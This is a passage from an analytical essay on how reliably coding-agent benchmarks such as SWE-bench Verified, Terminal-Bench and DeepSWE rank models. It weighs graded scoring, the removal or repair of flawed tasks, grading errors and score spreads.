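Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests with numerical scores. The top ten models form three tiers when ranked by contest performance. When they regraded the same runs as a pass or a fail against the median human contestant, the top ten became a single tier, and five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant, but the pass-or-fail score didn't record by how much.

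The usual remedy is to set a higher bar. When a run had to match the contest winner, the newer top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on every problem. A single bar separates only models within a narrow range of ability, and raising it moves that range without widening it.

Their alternative gives credit on a continuous scale. For a positive quantity *J*, such as running time, a submission's score is:

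s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

*G* is 1 if the submission passes a validity check and 0 otherwise. J_base is a baseline solution's result, and J_ref is a strong reference solution's result. Suppose the baseline takes 80 seconds, the reference 20 and the submission 10. The reference is four times as fast as the baseline and the submission is eight times as fast, so the score is log 8 / log 4 = 1.5. A solution that only matches the reference scores 1. The cap of 3 keeps one very high result from dominating the average.

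Dong and colleagues tried the idea on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity and then discard it. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes and fails. On one portfolio optimisation task, all their runs passed, but Opus's median program ran 10.9 times as fast as its starting point, while the other models' ran only 1.3 times as fast. This is good evidence that a pass can hide large differences on a single task, but the evidence about the overall ranking is weaker. The measurements separated only one of the tied pairs, Opus and Gemini, and that difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared only passing runs.

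Graded credit also doesn't suit most repository tasks, because a bug fix usually has no natural quantity to maximise. Where a pass-or-fail score still separates the leaders, a continuous score can separate them less well. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, the official grading split the top ten into four tiers, while the new score split them into three. Because the formula multiplies everything by *G*, a wrong verdict at the validity check still makes the whole score wrong.

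### Removing or repairing flawed tasks

An evaluator can drop the tasks that an audit flagged and recalculate the ranking, rather than re-grade submissions. Wang and colleagues did this with the findings of their Auto Benchmark Audit, once dropping every flagged task and once dropping only those with a major issue. The top three places on SWE-bench Verified stayed the same both times, but several lower entries moved a long way.

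| Entry | Public rank | All flagged tasks dropped | Only major issues dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| ACoder | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Warp | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 7 | 14 |

Warp rises seven places with the broad filter and falls four with the narrow one, so it is hard to believe that either filter gives its true rank. With all flagged tasks dropped, the entries from fourth to fifteenth place lie within 0.8 points of each other, a difference of at most four tasks. A shift of eight places within that range is very weak evidence about ability.

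The changes on Terminal-Bench 2 are harder to dismiss. Three of its entries used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in different harnesses.

| Harness | Public score | Only major issues dropped | All flagged tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| TongAgents | 80.2% | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| ForgeCode | 78.4% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.8% | 82.2% | 87.5% |

TongAgents led Terminus-KIRA by 5.4 points in the public results but trails it slightly once all the flagged tasks are removed, so its lead must have come from those tasks. Its developers may have adapted the harness to the benchmark's unstated requirements, in which case the filter removed an unfair advantage. But by the auditor's definition, a capable developer can solve a task that has only a minor issue, so dropping such tasks may also have removed evidence that TongAgents is better. The narrow filter keeps them and preserves the public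 ranking.

Repairing defective tasks keeps more of the benchmark than removing them. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on version 2.1, in which they had repaired the 28 defective tasks. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose three places, and its score increased by over seven points more than the general trend predicted.

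The trend line was new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score, so an agent that scored 70% on the old version would be expected to score about 75% on the new one. If all agents had shared the same error rates and the repairs had removed those errors, the slope would be 1 / (1 − a − b). A slope of 1.04 would then mean that *a* and *b* added up to only about 4%, much lower than the 31% of tasks that had defects. The comparison is rough, since noise in the old scores flattens the slope, and the two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little to gain from them. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the share of defective tasks as the share of wrong verdicts.

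Repairing a benchmark does not create differences between the leading models either. On the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues report scores of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. They also selected 51 hard tasks, each of which at least two of five model families had failed. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30, although the two tied on the other 591. The hard tasks still did not separate the top four systems. The gaps on this set may depend on which five families were used to select it.

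### DeepSWE's wider spread

According to VentureBeat, the models on Datacurve's first leaderboard ranged over 70 points on DeepSWE but only 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve presents this as a sign that DeepSWE detects real differences that the older benchmark misses. Grading errors do compress scores, which partly supports this argument, and the error model gives a rough estimate of the compression.

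If Datacurve's own figures are read as error rates, SWE-Bench Pro shrinks the gaps between models to 67.5% of their true size, so a spread of 30 points would correspond to a true spread of about 44. DeepSWE's claimed errors are so rare that correcting for them would widen its spread only from 70 points to 71. Shared grading errors therefore explain about 14 points of the 40-point difference between the two spreads. Most of the rest probably comes from the tasks, since DeepSWE's reference solutions add about five times as much code as SWE-Bench Pro's. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE, and correcting for the claimed errors would widen that difference by raising the 39% to about 45%.

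A wide spread in scores can also come from something the benchmark was not meant to measure. If DeepSWE's standard harness holds some models back more than others, it widens the spread for a reason other than their programming ability.

False acceptances may also widen the spread. The simple model assumes that weak and strong models have the same *a*, but a weak test is more likely to accept a nearly correct solution than a badly wrong one. Haiku 4.5 passed nothing, so removing false acceptances would not lower its score. GPT-5.5 scored 70%, and if TestJack's average refutation rate were right and applied to this model, its score would fall to about 40% and the spread would narrow.

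DeepSWE's wider spread of scores does not make it better at telling models apart. With one run per model, the smallest significant lead is about 8.8 points on DeepSWE and 2.9 on SWE-Bench Pro, so DeepSWE's 70-point range contains about eight such leads and SWE-Bench Pro's 30-point range contains about ten. On the first DeepSWE leaderboard, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 56% to 54%, a difference of about two tasks.

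Better evidence of validity would be agreement between DeepSWE's ranking and a blind review by expert developers.

### The dispute over continued use

OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified, but one of the benchmark's creators defended it on the discussion site Hacker News. The co-creator agreed that the benchmark was saturated after an Anthropic model reached 93.9%, but argued that developers whose models score lower still have room to improve and that newer benchmarks in the SWE-bench family were not yet saturated.

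This defence is strongest for large gaps. Suppose one model truly solves 90% of the tasks and another 40%, and the grader accepts 8.5% of wrong solutions from both. To reverse their order, the grader would have to reject more than half of the stronger model's correct solutions, even if it rejected none of the weaker model's. The audits give no evidence of errors that uneven. With true rates of 93% and 90%, rejecting just over 3% of the first model's correct solutions would reverse the order, even with no other errors. A participant in the thread made the same distinction, trusting a comparison of 90% with 40% but not one of 93% with 90%.

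Dan and colleagues point out that most developers are not choosing between the two best models, and that smaller and cheaper systems still differ clearly on their repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. They add that once every task is known to be solvable, a benchmark is useful for comparing cost and speed, and for noticing when a new version of a product has broken something.

Abandoning a benchmark also has a drawback, because old results can no longer be compared with new ones. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that accompany a new model's release, from seven companies. Only a third of the agentic results in a card used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness as those for the company's previous flagship model. A benchmark with stable errors might have measured progress better than a series of replacements.

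Replies in the thread pointed out that the co-creator's argument is weaker as an answer to OpenAI, which had objected to faulty tests and memorised solutions, not just saturation. A model with a middling score has room to improve, but it may also have memorised the published fixes. Another participant suggested trusting the scores of models that have not been over-optimised for the benchmark, but it is unclear how anyone outside the company would know which models those are.

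OpenAI has a good case about the strongest models. Its February audit judged 82 of the 500 tasks flawed. To score 93.9%, a model must pass about 52 of those 82 even if it solves every other task. Some of the 82 may be fairer than the auditors thought, and capable models can guess some missing details. But when tests require details that the request omits, a company whose model's score rises from 90% to 93% cannot tell how much of the gain comes from better programming. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that human screening could not control what happened after the tasks were published. Repairing the tests also would not remove the solutions a model has already learned.

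METR's study with maintainers supports treating a benchmark score as one piece of evidence among several. The grader and the maintainers agreed on the best of the five models but disagreed sharply about GPT-5. Better tests would probably not have resolved this disagreement, because one of the maintainers' main objections was to the quality of GPT-5's code.
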